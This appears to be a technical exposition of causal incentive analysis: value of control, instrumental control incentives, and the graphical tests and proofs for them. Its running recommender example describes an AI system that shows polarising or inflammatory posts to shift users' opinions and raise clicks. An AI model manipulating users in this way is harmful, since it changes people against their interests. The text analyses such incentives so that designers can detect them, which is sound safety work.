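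Under the graphical test, all nonrequisite observations can safely be ignored at once, even when some observations duplicate others. Suppose Mr Jones hears the same weather bulletin on the radio and on television. Either broadcast is useless to him if he has the other, but losing both would leave him worse off. If both stations read out a bulletin that he cannot see for himself, each broadcast is d-connected to the grass through the bulletin and the weather, so the arrows from both broadcasts to his decision are kept. If the television station copies the radio, only the arrow from the television is removed.

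In general, no path can connect utility to a group of nonrequisite observations. If one did, the part of it from the utility node to the first member of the group it meets would contain no other member that could block it. That first member would then be d-connected to utility even given all the others, so it would not be nonrequisite.

The first step of the main proof depends on what the wizard can do. A soft intervention can make a variable depend only on its existing causes, and the newspaper has none in the graph. A wizard who could give the newspaper a new cause might have it delivered only on sunny days, which would make it worth as much to Mr Jones as a perfect forecast. But this would add an arrow from the weather to the newspaper, so the analyst would have to repeat the test on the new graph.

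### Building a model for every remaining path

The other half of the theorem is completeness: if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to utility, then X has value of control in at least one model with that graph. No test that uses only the graph could therefore rule out value of control for X. Everitt and colleagues prove completeness by constructing such a model, and the construction depends on whether the path goes through the decision.

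If it does not, the model is very simple. X is 0, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the remaining variables are 0. Utility is then 0 under every policy. A wizard who sets X to 1 raises it to 1. For the path from the weather to the grass, this gives a lawn whose value depends only on the weather, with a sprinkler that has no effect. Such a lawn is unrealistic but fits the graph, because an arrow allows an effect without requiring one. (The printed proof ends this case by claiming an instrumental control incentive, but this must be a slip for value of control, since X may be something that the decision cannot affect.)

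If the path does go through the decision, X can help only by improving what the decision-maker knows. Let the weather be +1 for sun or −1 for rain, with equal probability, let the decision be +1 for watering or −1 for not watering, and let utility be their product. Mr Jones then gets 1 if his decision matches the weather and −1 otherwise. The forecast is always 0, so it carries no information about the weather, and he gets 0 on average under every policy. If a wizard makes the forecast copy the weather, Mr Jones can copy the forecast and always get 1. As in the guessing game with the coin, forcing the forecast to a constant would not help.

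Setting X to a constant can be enough if X lies further back on the path. Suppose the forecast comes from a weather station, with X = 1 if the station works and X = 0 if it is broken, and the forecast is X times the weather. A broken station always forecasts 0. Setting X to 1 repairs the station and raises expected utility from 0 to 1. The proof in *Agent Incentives* sets X to 1 in every case where the path goes through the decision, but this would not work if X were the forecast itself. The theorem still holds, and the 2019 proof by Everitt and colleagues treats an observed X separately, having the wizard restore the connection between X and what it used to measure.

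An observation may also be requisite only because of another observation. Suppose the forecasting office now sends its forecast in code. Each day it tosses a coin to choose a key, +1 or −1, broadcasts the product of the key and the weather, and prints the key in the newspaper. Neither number is useful to Mr Jones alone, since the key is a coin toss and the broadcast is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the weather. But if he multiplies them, the key cancels out and he gets the weather. In the graph, the newspaper is connected to the grass by the path newspaper ← key → broadcast ← weather → grass. The broadcast is a collider, and the path is open because Mr Jones hears the broadcast. If the newspaper comes out blank, he can expect only 0, and a wizard who gets the key printed raises this to 1.

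The proof of completeness uses the same construction for paths with any number of colliders. Each observed collider shows only whether two hidden signs agree, but the decision-maker can multiply all her observations to recover the sign she has to match. Without the observation at the start of the path, she knows where the signs change but not whether the last one is + or −, so she can do no better than guess.

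Dependence is not enough to make an observation useful, so the proof cannot be shortened by relying only on the fact that d-connected variables are dependent in at least one model. Suppose an observation shows Mr Jones whether watering will give him 5 for certain or an even chance of 0 and 10. His utility depends on what he sees, but watering is worth 5 on average in both cases, so the observation should never change his decision. According to Everitt and colleagues, Nielsen and Jensen's attempted proof in 1999 failed because it established only that utility depended on the observation.

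### Intervention incentives

The theorem first appeared in the 2019 paper, as a test for what Everitt and colleagues then called an "intervention incentive". They also named the two ways a variable can pass the test, and one variable can pass in both ways. Mr Jones would have an incentive for direct control of the weather, because the weather affects the grass by a path that doesn't go through his decision. His incentive to control the forecast would be an incentive for information.

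The name avoided the word "control", but "incentive" is also misleading, since people normally use it for something that affects behaviour. Carey and colleagues, including two who had co-written the 2019 paper, made this criticism a year later with their example of the chess program. In a simple graph of the example, the program's move and the opponent's immediate resignation each have an arrow to the result of the game, but there is no arrow from the move to the resignation. The path from the resignation to the result does not involve the program's decision, so it survives in the minimal reduction, and the resignation passes the test.

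The test gives the right answer here. Suppose a win is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the program wins 60 per cent of its games with its best play, and the opponent never resigns at once. The power to make the opponent resign is then worth 0.4. But this number doesn't help predict what the program will play. Carey and colleagues therefore concluded that the 2019 definitions "overstate the incentives shaping an agent's policy". They had the same objection to "observation incentive", the 2019 name for positive value of information, because a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken would still have an observation incentive for the altitude.

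The 2019 paper did offer a reason to care about variables that an agent cannot influence in the model: the model may leave out some of the agent's abilities. Everitt and colleagues point out that certain sequences of button presses can make the game *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code. The game's designers probably wouldn't have drawn an arrow from the buttons to the program's code. If designers may have overlooked some of an agent's abilities, they can use a list of everything it would gain from controlling to decide what to protect. This is a good reason to calculate value of control, but it does not mean that a chess program with an accurate graph has an incentive to control the resignation.

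To predict behaviour, Carey and colleagues proposed a narrower concept, which *Agent Incentives* calls the instrumental control incentive. In the example of Mr Jones's lawn, it excludes the weather and the forecast because running the sprinkler changes neither.

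## Instrumental control incentives: the definition

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if he can change it and has a use for the change. The definition must therefore exclude the weather, which Mr Jones would like to control but cannot. It must also exclude things he can change but has no use for. For example, if the spray reaches a neighbour's rain gauge, his decision affects the gauge, but the gauge has no effect on his lawn.

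An instrumental control incentive also requires that the particular change the decision makes to the variable affects utility. Suppose a fan can cool a greenhouse from 21 degrees to 20, and the plants die above 30. The fan affects the temperature, and the temperature affects the plants, but this cooling does nothing for the plants. A definition that required only the two separate effects would wrongly count this case as an instrumental control incentive.

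### Joining the two effects

Carey and colleagues introduce their definition of an instrumental control incentive with the example of a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test. She is deciding whether to put a lecture online, which would affect their results both directly and through attendance. Student illness also affects attendance.

They first imagine that the lecturer could set a variable X to any value. If setting X to x would change her utility, the potential response U_x differs from U. Illness meets this condition, since healthier students would come to more lectures. They then consider how her decision can affect X. Under the decision d, X takes the value X_d, which always equals X if no directed path leads from D to X. Putting a lecture online doesn't affect whether students are ill, so illness fails this second condition, while attendance meets both.

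The nested counterfactual U_{X_d} joins the two effects. It is the utility that would result if X were as it would have been under the decision d, but the decision itself stayed the same. Calculating it takes two steps, with the same background values in both:

1. Set D to d and calculate X. Call the result x.
2. Return to the actual decision, set X to x, and calculate U.

Suppose the lecturer keeps her lecture offline, and d is the decision to put it online. U_{X_d} is then the utility if some students stayed at home as if they could watch a recording, even though there is none. In the greenhouse, U_{X_d} equals U because the plants do equally well at 20 and 21 degrees.

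An instrumental control incentive is present on X, in a context pa that the decision-maker observes, if for every optimal policy π* there is a decision d such that

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

The context pa is one combination of values of the observed variables. If there is nothing to observe, the condition "given pa" drops out.

### The recommender's incentive

The recommender's only optimal policy is to always show the polarising post, which gets 6.4 clicks on average. The only alternative is the neutral post. The nested counterfactual keeps the polarising post on the screen but gives each user the opinion they would have had after the neutral one.

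| ε_O | Share of users | Actual clicks | Opinion after a neutral post | Clicks on the polarising post with that opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7 | polarised | 7 |
| 2 to 8 | 70% | 7 | not polarised | 4 |
| 9 or 10 | 20% | 4 | not polarised | 4 |

The average falls from 6.4 to 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.3, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. The polarising post's effect on opinions adds an average of 2.1 clicks, all from the users in the middle row, who each click 3 more times because the post has polarised them.

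The nested counterfactual removes only the influence that comes from showing one post instead of the other. Two similar calculations give different answers. Actually switching to the neutral post reduces clicks by only 1.1, because the neutral post is more attractive in itself, which makes up for some of the lost influence. Forcing every user to be unpolarised while showing the polarising post would give 4 clicks instead of 4.3, because it would also change the users whom either post would polarise.

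### One decision in two copies

It is not obvious how to tell whether an agent wants to control a variable X that it can already influence. Everitt and colleagues point out that giving the agent full control of X and checking whether it benefits would just measure value of control again. They suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts only through X and one that acts in every other way. If the copy that acts through X affects utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

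For the recommender, one copy determines which post shapes the user's opinion, and the other determines which post the user sees when deciding whether to click. This gives four combinations.

| | Opinion shaped by the neutral post | Opinion shaped by the polarising post |
|---|---|---|
| **User sees the neutral post** | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| **User sees the polarising post** | 4.3 | 6.4 |

The real recommender must use the same post for both purposes, so it can only get 5.3 or 6.4. To apply the definition, we hold the visible post at its optimal value, polarising, and vary the post that shapes the opinion. This compares 6.4 with 4.3 in the bottom row.

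A recommender that could set the copies separately would choose the top right cell, with 7.4 clicks. This is less than the 8 clicks it could get with a wizard's help, because the wizard can polarise everyone, while the copy that shapes opinions can only have the effects of a real post.

Epidemiologists use a similar device. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), Robins, Richardson and Shpitser divide smoking into exposure to nicotine and exposure to everything else in a cigarette. Ordinary smokers get both together, but a nicotine-free cigarette would separate them. If nicotine caused harm only through one intermediate condition, and the other components caused harm only in other ways, researchers could use the new cigarette to measure how much harm passed through that condition. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) credits the idea to Robins and Richardson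 in 2010.

Real components do not always separate the effects in this way. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) considers knee surgery that helps patients partly by changing their walking speed. The quality of the artificial knee and the skill of the surgeon are separate components of the treatment, but both are likely to affect walking speed, so neither isolates the effect that does not pass through it. The same is probably true of a polarising post, since the features that attract clicks may be the ones that change opinions. The two copies therefore help explain the definition, but they need not correspond to anything a designer could build.

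### Why the definition covers every optimal policy

A decision-maker has no instrumental control incentive on X if at least one of its optimal policies does not rely on influencing X. Suppose the recommender could also show a music video that gets exactly 6.4 clicks from every user, whatever their opinion. Always showing the video would then be optimal, and the user's opinion would not affect the number of clicks, so the incentive would disappear. If the video got 6.3 clicks, only the polarising post would be optimal and the incentive would return.

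The absence of an incentive is therefore only a weak assurance about what a system will do. With the video at 6.4, the video and the polarising post are tied, so a recommender that maximises clicks may still choose the post.

### Why the context matters

Averaging over contexts can hide an incentive. Suppose the recommender can see which of two equally large groups a user belongs to. Users in group A behave as before. In group B, the posts change opinions in the same way, but a polarised user makes 3 fewer clicks, and the polarising post by itself gets 8 clicks instead of 4. The neutral post by itself still gets 5. The polarising post therefore gets an average of 8 − 0.8 × 3 = 5.6 clicks in group B and the neutral one gets 5 − 0.1 × 3 = 4.7, so the polarising post is optimal for both groups.

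If we give users the opinions that a neutral post would have produced, the average falls from 6.4 to 4.3 in group A and rises from 5.6 to 7.7 in group B. The average over all users is 6.0 with or without the change, but conditioning on the group shows that the recommender's influence on opinions matters in both groups.

The definition does average over whatever the decision-maker cannot observe. Suppose again that a gambler calls heads or tails without seeing the coin, and that he gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Replacing the result of his call with the result of the other call would swap his wins and losses, and he would still get 0.5 on average. There is no instrumental control incentive on the result, because he doesn't know which call would help. If he could see the coin before calling, he would always win. The incentive would then be present, because replacing the result with that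 of the wrong call would reduce his payoff from 1 to 0.

### Why "not equal" instead of "less than"

The definition's condition holds whether the alternative effect on X would leave the decision-maker worse or better off. Carey and colleagues say the decision-maker could either benefit from controlling X or lose utility by losing control of it. In group A, the recommender relies on its influence over opinions, while in group B it shows the polarising post despite that influence. If the definition used "less than" instead of "not equal", the recommender would have the incentive only in group A.

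The incentive remains after the media literacy course, even though the course made the neutral post optimal. If users saw the neutral post but had the opinions that a polarising post would now produce, 30 per cent of them would have polarised opinions, and clicks would rise from 5.3 to 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.9. The recommender would gain 0.6 clicks by influencing opinions but lose 1 click by showing the less attractive polarising post, so it shows the neutral one.

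This makes the incentive broader than its name suggests. Everitt and colleagues chose the word "instrumental" because control of X is a tool for achieving utility, which fits group A but not group B. Their informal definition is closer to the formula, since they ask whether the agent's choice would matter if it could choose how to influence X independently of its other effects. A choice can matter because it would do harm, so the presence of an incentive is not enough to predict whether the agent will push X, or in which direction.

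### Three wordings

The definition has changed slightly since 2020, when its name was simply "control incentive". An extended version came out in 2025.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies to** | one variable | one variable | a set of variables |
| **Context** | some context with positive probability, possibly a different one for each optimal policy | one given context | one given context |
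| **Alternative decision** | some d, possibly a different one for each optimal policy | d, without "some" or "every" | d, without "some" or "every" |

The change to the context is harmless, because any model that meets the 2020 condition has the incentive in at least one particular context, even if different optimal policies rely on X in different contexts. Suppose instead that in each context at least one optimal policy does not rely on X. The decision-maker could combine these policies, following in each context one that does not rely on X there. The combined policy would also be optimal, because with a single decision the best choice in one context does not depend on what she would do in another. It would not rely on X in any context, so the model would fail the 2020 condition. The later wording has the advantage of locating the incentive in a particular context. It omits the requirement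 that the context have positive probability, but an expectation given an impossible context would be undefined anyway.

The definition does not say whether its condition must hold for some decision d or for every d. Everitt and colleagues evidently mean "some", since they use a single value, d = 0, to prove that a model has the incentive. The 2025 version does the same. If the condition had to hold for every d, it would have to hold for the decision that the agent makes anyway. X_d would then equal X, so no model would have the incentive.

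It also matters whether the same d has to work for every optimal policy. Suppose a woman can wait for a friend at the north or south gate of a park, and her phone automatically tells the friend which gate she has chosen. She gets 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise, so both gates are optimal. If she always goes north, only changing the message to "south" affects her payoff, because it sends the friend to the wrong gate. If she always goes south, only changing it to "north" does. No single alternative works for both policies, so under a definition that required one, there would be no incentive on the message, even though she cannot reliably meet her friend without it. The 2020 wording and the definition above both avoid this problem by letting d depend on the policy.

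The incentive also has no single size, because the effect can vary with the choice of d and the definition only requires it to be nonzero for some d. Suppose the recommender had a third post that earned 5 clicks and polarised nobody. With that post as the alternative, the nested counterfactual would be 4.0 instead of 4.3, and the effect through opinions would be 2.4 instead of 2.1.

### Natural indirect effects

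The recommender's 2.1 clicks are what statisticians call a natural indirect effect. Mediation analysis divides a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined these parts in 1992. They called them the "total indirect effect" and the "pure direct effect", according to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), and Judea Pearl later adopted the same definitions as natural effects. In these terms, as Carey and colleagues note, a control incentive requires that under every optimal policy, some alternative decision in some context has a nonzero average natural indirect effect on utility through X.

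In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl explains why indirect effects are harder to define than direct ones. Holding the mediator fixed isolates the direct effect, but no variable lies on the direct arrow from treatment to outcome, so the indirect effect can't be isolated by holding another variable fixed. Pearl instead leaves the treatment unchanged and changes the mediator. In his example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects their recovery. The indirect effect is the change in recovery rates if doctors withheld the drug but gave each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had received the drug.

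Pearl also describes using this quantity to work out what a firm would gain by bluffing a competitor into believing it had made a certain decision. The bluff changes the competitor's reaction but not what the firm actually does, so the two copies of the decision differ in practice. If the firm's actual decision is the only optimal one, and a bluff would change its expected profit, the firm has an instrumental control incentive on the competitor's reaction.

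For the recommender, changing from the neutral post to the polarising one directly loses 1.0 click and gains 2.1 through opinions, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total gain of 1.1. In general, the indirect effect depends on which treatment the researcher holds fixed. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that if the direct effect is measured from the untreated state, the two effects add up to the total only when the indirect effect is measured with the treatment in place. The recommender's indirect effect is 2.1 with either post only because a polarised opinion adds 3 clicks to each.

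The choice of starting state can determine whether there is any effect at all. Pearl considers a patient who takes aspirin only if given a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. Suppose aspirin alone does nothing. If we start from the untreated state, neither the drug alone nor aspirin alone helps, so both natural effects are zero even though the two together cure the patient. If we start from the treated state, taking away the aspirin prevents the cure. The instrumental control incentive always starts from an optimal policy. A doctor who wants to cure this patient will give the drug, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the aspirin.

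### What experiments can establish

No experiment can first give each user the opinion they would have had after a neutral post and then show them a polarising one. To do this, researchers would have to test the same people with and without the treatment, a general point that Pearl attributes to Robins and Greenland.

The average effect may still be calculable from ordinary probabilities. Pearl shows that this is possible in the simple graph of the recommender if the background variables are independent, as they are in a structural causal influence model. The formula uses the average clicks on a polarising post for each opinion, and weights them by how the probability of that opinion changes between the posts:

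7 × (0.1 − 0.8) + 4 × (0.9 − 0.2) = −2.1.

The result is negative because the formula describes a change from the polarising post to the neutral one. The formula does not contain the individual numbers ε_O, so any mechanism with the same probabilities would give the same result.

This can fail if the decision affects another variable that influences both X and utility. Suppose an app greets its user with one of two messages. After either message, the user is equally likely to be in a lively or a calm mood, and chooses music to suit it. The app gets a utility of 1 if the music suits the mood, plus 0.1 for using the first message, so it always uses the first. Is there an incentive on the choice of music?

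If the message has no effect on anyone's mood, the user would choose the same music after either message, and there is no incentive. But perhaps each user would be lively after one message and calm after the other. Music that suited the mood after the second message would then clash with the mood after the first, and the app would get 0.1 instead of 1.1, so there is an incentive. The probabilities are the same in both cases under every possible intervention on the message, the mood and the music, so no experiment can show which case is true, as in the lawn example.

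The difficulty is that the mood has to take two values at once. Its value under the second message determines the music, and its value under the first determines whether that music suits the user. This is an example of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, which travels along some paths from the decision while the others behave as if the decision had not changed. To calculate one, he changes the inputs to each function separately, using the new value on the chosen paths and the old value elsewhere. For a graph with a similar structure, he notes that the effect along the chosen path cannot be calculated from the probabilities, even with independent background variables. An instrumental control incentive is always well defined once the modeller has specified the functions, but in such graphs its presence can depend on a choice of functions that no data could justify.

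### An incentive without value of control

Everitt and colleagues call the instrumental control incentive a refinement of value of control to variables the agent can influence. In a particular model, however, a variable may have the incentive without having value of control.

Let D be the position of a light switch, X the state of the lamp and U the benefit of light, each either 0 or 1. If X = D and U = X, the best decision is to turn the switch on, which gives a utility of 1. Controlling the lamp directly could not raise utility further, so the lamp's value of control is 0. But if the lamp took the state it would have with the switch off, utility would fall to 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the lamp.

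If the switch worked only half the time, the person in the dark room would get 0.5 on average. A wizard could add another 0.5, so the lamp would have both value of control and an instrumental control incentive. This model has the same graph as the first. Everitt and colleagues' description is correct at the level of graphs, because any graph that admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable other than the decision also admits value of control for that variable. The examples so far cover every combination of the two properties in particular models.

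| Example | Variable | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable switch | lamp | 0 | present |
| Unreliable switch | lamp | 0.5 | present |
| Recommender | user's opinion | 1.6 | present |
| Chess program | opponent's resignation | 0.4 | absent |
| Bet on a hidden coin | result | 0.5 | absent |
| Bet on a visible coin | result | 0 | present |
| Mr Jones's lawn | newspaper | 0 | absent |

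An analyst who looked for manipulation using value of control could miss the most effective manipulators. Suppose the polarising post polarised every user and was as attractive in itself as the neutral one. It would get 5 + 3 = 8 clicks from each user, and a wizard could not add any. But with the opinions that a neutral post would have produced, it would get only 5.3, so 2.7 of those clicks would depend on the recommender's influence over its users.

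## The directed-path test for instrumental control incentives

Determining whether a model has an instrumental control incentive requires a function for every variable, but the graph alone is often enough to rule the incentive out. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to a utility node. As before, a graph admits the incentive if at least one model with that graph has it in at least one context.

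X may be the utility node itself. Everitt, Fox and colleagues write in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that the variable must sit "on, or at the end of" the path. In the example of Mr Jones's lawn, the only directed path from the sprinkler leads straight to the grass, so apart from the decision, only the grass passes the test.

An analyst can check the two halves of the path separately. If one directed path leads from D to X and another leads from X to a utility node, joining them gives the required path. The two paths share only X, because any other shared node would come both before and after X, which is impossible in an acyclic graph. The analyst can therefore mark everything downstream of the decision and everything upstream of a utility node, then pick out the variables with both marks.

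### The recommender graph, node by node

The recommender graph in *Agent Incentives* has two more variables than the small version used so far. One is the user's original opinions, and the other is the recommender's model of those opinions, which is all it observes before choosing posts. The graph has six arrows:

- original opinions → model of opinions
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- model of opinions → posts
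- posts → influenced opinions
- posts → clicks
- influenced opinions → clicks

The posts are the decision and the clicks are the utility.

The original opinions fail the test because no directed path leads to them from the posts. The model of opinions fails for the same reason, since its only connection to the posts is an arrow pointing towards them. The influenced opinions pass because they lie on the path from the posts to the clicks, and the clicks pass because they are at the end of it. The theorem as printed also lets X be the decision, so the posts pass too, but this only means that the choice of posts can affect the number of clicks. Everitt and colleagues leave the posts out of their list of nodes that pass.

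The test for value of control gives a different result. A node X passes if there is a directed path from X to utility in the minimal reduction, which is the graph without the arrows from useless observations. Here the minimal reduction is the whole graph, because the model of opinions helps predict how the user will react. Every node has a directed path to the clicks, so all four nodes other than the decision pass.

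Everitt and colleagues suggest that one reason a recommender might influence opinions is that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worries that such systems change people to make them more predictable.

A small model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Each user starts out left-wing or right-wing with equal probability, and the recommender's model of the user is correct 70 per cent of the time. The recommender can show a left-wing series of posts, a right-wing series or an inflammatory one. The two partisan series leave opinions unchanged, and each gets 10 clicks from a user who agrees with it and none from anyone else. The inflammatory series makes every user angry. It gets 8 clicks from an angry user and would get 2 from a calm one.

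If the recommender shows the partisan series that matches its model of the user, it gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 clicks on average. The inflammatory series gets 8 from every user, so it is the only optimal choice, whatever the model's output.

Someone who controlled any one of the four other variables could raise this to 10. They could make every user left-wing from the start, make the model of opinions perfect, make every user left-wing after any series, or set the number of clicks to 10. To check for an instrumental control incentive, we instead keep the inflammatory series on the screen and give each variable the value it would have had under the matching partisan series.

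| Variable | Test for value of control | Test for instrumental control incentive | Value of control in this model | Clicks if the variable were as under the partisan series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | passes | fails | 2 | 8 |
| Model of opinions | passes | fails | 2 | 8 |
| Influenced opinions | passes | passes | 2 | 2 |
| Clicks | passes | passes | 2 | 7 |

All four variables have the same value of control, so it doesn't indicate that the recommender works by making users angry. The last column does indicate this, because only its entries for the influenced opinions and the clicks differ from the actual 8.

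### Why a missing path rules out the incentive

The test is sound because forcing a variable to a value can change only that variable and its descendants. Both papers cite a 1997 article by David Galles and Judea Pearl, who proved this by induction. The induction goes through the variables one at a time, each after its causes, with the background values fixed. If a variable is not downstream of the intervention, none of its parents is either, so its function receives the same inputs as before and returns the same value.

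Now suppose no directed path runs from D through X to a utility node. Then either no directed path leads from D to X, or none leads from X to a utility node.

If there is no directed path from D to X, changing the decision to d does not change X, so X_d = X for every setting of the background variables. The nested counterfactual U_{X_d} then sets X to the value it already has, so every later function receives its usual inputs and U_{X_d} = U. For example, the recommender's model of opinions would be the same whichever posts the recommender went on to show, so setting it to its value under other posts does not change U.

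If there is no directed path from X to a utility node, changing X does not change utility, even if the decision affects X. For example, Mr Jones's sprinkler raises the reading on his neighbour's rain gauge, but forcing the gauge to any reading x leaves Mr Jones's lawn as it was, so U_x = U for every x. The reading the gauge would have had with the sprinkler off is one of these values of x, so again U_{X_d} = U.

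In both cases the two utilities are equal for every setting of the background variables. Their averages are therefore equal in every context, while an instrumental control incentive requires them to differ:

E_π[U_{X_d} | pa] = E_π[U | pa].

This argument proves a stronger result than the theorem states. The equality holds for each individual user, so it would also hold if the recommender's objective depended on the variability of its clicks as well as their average. It also holds under every policy π, including bad ones. Even a half-trained recommender cannot gain or lose clicks by influencing a variable that fails the test, because no such influence reaches the clicks.

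### Building a model for every path

The test is also complete: whenever the required path exists, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing one. They call the nodes on the path Z_0, Z_1, ..., Z_n, where Z_0 is the decision D, Z_n is a utility node U, and X is one of the nodes on the path. The model works as follows:

1. The decision-maker sets D to 0 or 1.
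2. Each later node on the path copies the node before it.
3. Every other variable is always 0, including any other utility nodes.

Total utility then equals D. Choosing 1 gives a utility of 1 and choosing 0 gives 0, so the best decision is 1.

To calculate the nested counterfactual, take d = 0 as the alternative decision. Under this decision, X would be 0. Now return to the actual decision, D = 1, and set X to 0. The nodes after X copy the 0 until it reaches utility, so

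E_π*[U_{X_0} | pa] = 0, while E_π*[U | pa] = 1.

The definition requires this difference under every optimal policy. An observation cannot be a descendant of the decision, so no observation lies on the path, and all observations are always 0. Only one context can therefore occur. A policy that chooses 1 with probability p in this context has an expected utility of p, so it is optimal only if p = 1. Every optimal policy thus makes the same choice there, and the calculation applies to all of them. (Everitt and colleagues speak of "the only optimal policy", which is slightly too strong, since optimal policies can differ in contexts that never occur. This makes no difference to the proof.)

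The recommender graph also has a direct arrow from the posts to the clicks. The recommender can't always find an optimal policy that relies on this arrow alone, so the incentive on opinions can remain. In the construction, the influenced opinions copy the posts, and the clicks copy the influenced opinions. The function for the clicks doesn't depend directly on the posts, so the recommender can get clicks only by changing opinions.

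Carey and colleagues had already used the same model in the appendix to their 2020 paper, where they wrote it as a single formula:

f_V = Z_{i−1} if V is Z_i for some i from 1 to n, and f_V = 0 otherwise.

The background variables can have any probability distribution, because none of the functions uses them. The 2021 appendix describes the functions in words. Its proof for instrumental control incentives is much shorter than its proof for value of control, which needs hidden signs and products to handle paths that reach utility through the decision. The value of control proof has to describe someone who would decide better with more information, whereas here the decision-maker already knows that 1 is the best choice.

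The model used to prove each theorem would not prove the other. In the copying model, as in the reliable light switch example, X has no value of control. In the model from the value-of-control proof, when the path avoids the decision, X is fixed at 0 until a wizard changes it. The decision therefore cannot affect X, so there is no instrumental control incentive.

### Why no arrows need to be deleted

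The test for value of control requires the minimal reduction because a directed path from X to utility may pass through the decision, as the newspaper's path does in the Mr Jones's lawn example. In that case, an optimal policy may be able to ignore X.

The path in the instrumental control test starts at the decision, so it cannot contain an arrow into the decision without creating a cycle. The minimal reduction deletes only arrows into the decision, so it leaves the whole path in place.

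Every variable X, apart from the decision, that passes the instrumental control test also passes the test for value of control. The value of control test requires only a directed path from X to utility in the minimal reduction, and the part of the instrumental control path that runs from X to utility remains in that reduction.

The converse holds for variables downstream of the decision. If such a variable passes the value of control test, joining a path from the decision to the variable with the variable's path to utility gives the path that the instrumental control test requires. The two tests can therefore disagree only about variables that the decision cannot affect. Carey and colleagues illustrate each result with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. In a larger version of her graph, she knows how many graduate students are in the class and has read the reviews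 of her latest paper.

| Variable | Downstream of the decision | Test for value of control | Test for instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | yes | passes | passes |
| Test results | yes | passes | passes |
| Student illness | no | passes | fails |
| Number of graduate students | no | passes | fails |
| Paper reviews | no | fails | fails |

Illness and the number of graduate students both affect attendance, so she might like to control them, but her decision changes neither. She has seen the reviews, but like Mr Jones's newspaper, they contain no information about how the students will do.

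The instrumental control test doesn't use arrows into the decision, so its results do not depend on what the decision-maker observes. Suppose the recommender loses access to its model of the user's opinions. The model then has no directed path to the clicks, so it fails the test for value of control, but the influenced opinions still pass both tests. In the numerical example, posts chosen by guessing the user's politics would get only 5 clicks, while the inflammatory series would still get 8.

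Better information can change what the recommender does without removing the incentive. If its model of opinions were correct 90 per cent of the time, the matching partisan series would get 9 clicks, and the recommender would stop showing inflammatory posts. Its influence on opinions would still affect its clicks, since angry users would not click on partisan posts at all.

The test does require the arrows out of the decision, and those further downstream, to represent real causes. In the example of the sprinkler pump that always matches its switch, the best decision is to turn the switch on, for a utility of 0.7. If the pump stayed off although the switch was on, utility would be −0.3, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the pump. An analyst who left out the arrow from the pump to utility would wrongly conclude that there is none. Everitt and colleagues note that even a graph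 with this fault can be in the canonical form of Heckerman and Shachter, because that form requires the right descendants for the decision but not the right causes for every other variable.

### Sets of variables

The extended 2025 version, also a chapter of Carey's thesis, generalises the theorem from a single variable to a set of variables W. In the nested counterfactual U_{W_d}, all members of W together take the values they would have had under the decision d. A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on W if and only if a directed path from the decision to a utility node passes through at least one member of W.

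For soundness, suppose there is no such path. Members of W that are not downstream of the decision keep their actual values under d, so Carey drops them from the calculation. None of the remaining members can have a directed path to utility, because it would complete a path from the decision. Changing them all together therefore leaves utility as it was. (The thesis describes the remaining members as non-descendants of utility, which must be a slip for non-ancestors.)

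To prove completeness, Carey reuses the copying model, but the path may now pass through several members of W. Setting all of them interrupts the copying at each one, so only the last member's value reaches utility. With d = 0, this value is 0, and the nodes after it copy the 0 as before. Members of W off the path are always 0, so setting them to 0 has no effect. Utility again falls from 1 to 0.

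A set therefore passes the test exactly when at least one of its members passes alone. In the recommender graph, the set containing the original opinions and the model of opinions fails, and adding the influenced opinions makes it pass.

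## What a result about a graph does and does not show

The two graphical tests can rule out an incentive, but they can't confirm that a particular system has one. If a graph has no directed path from the decision through a variable to utility, no model with that graph has an instrumental control incentive on the variable, whatever its functions and probabilities. If there is such a path, at least one model with that graph has the incentive, but the system the analyst is studying may not have it. The same is true of value of control and directed paths in the minimal reduction.

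### A path without an incentive

Suppose an agent sets D to 0 or 1. A fair coin that it cannot see then determines whether X equals D or its opposite, and utility U equals X. The graph is D → X → U, so X passes the test for an instrumental control incentive. Yet X is 1 half the time whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal and gets 0.5 on average. Giving X the value it would have had under the other decision also leaves the average at 0.5:

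E[U_{X_0}] = E[U_{X_1}] = E[U] = 0.5.

There is therefore no instrumental control incentive on X. Someone able to set X to 1 would still raise expected utility by 0.5, so X has value of control.

This has the same structure as the bet on a hidden coin, which *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013, first published in 1995) uses to distinguish responsiveness from probabilistic dependence. A variable is responsive to a decision if, in at least one possible state of the world, a different decision would have changed it. Whether the bettor wins is therefore responsive to the bet, although it is probabilistically independent of it. The directed-path test checks for possible responses of this kind, while the incentive requires a change in average utility.

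An incentive can also be absent for other reasons. In the greenhouse, one degree of cooling made no difference to the plants, and the recommender with a music video had an optimal policy that did not rely on opinions.

### How exceptional these models are

The incentive is absent only if the coin is exactly fair. If X matches D with probability 0.51, the agent gets 0.51 by choosing 1 and 0.49 by choosing 0, so the incentive is present. This suggests that a path without an incentive is a rare coincidence.

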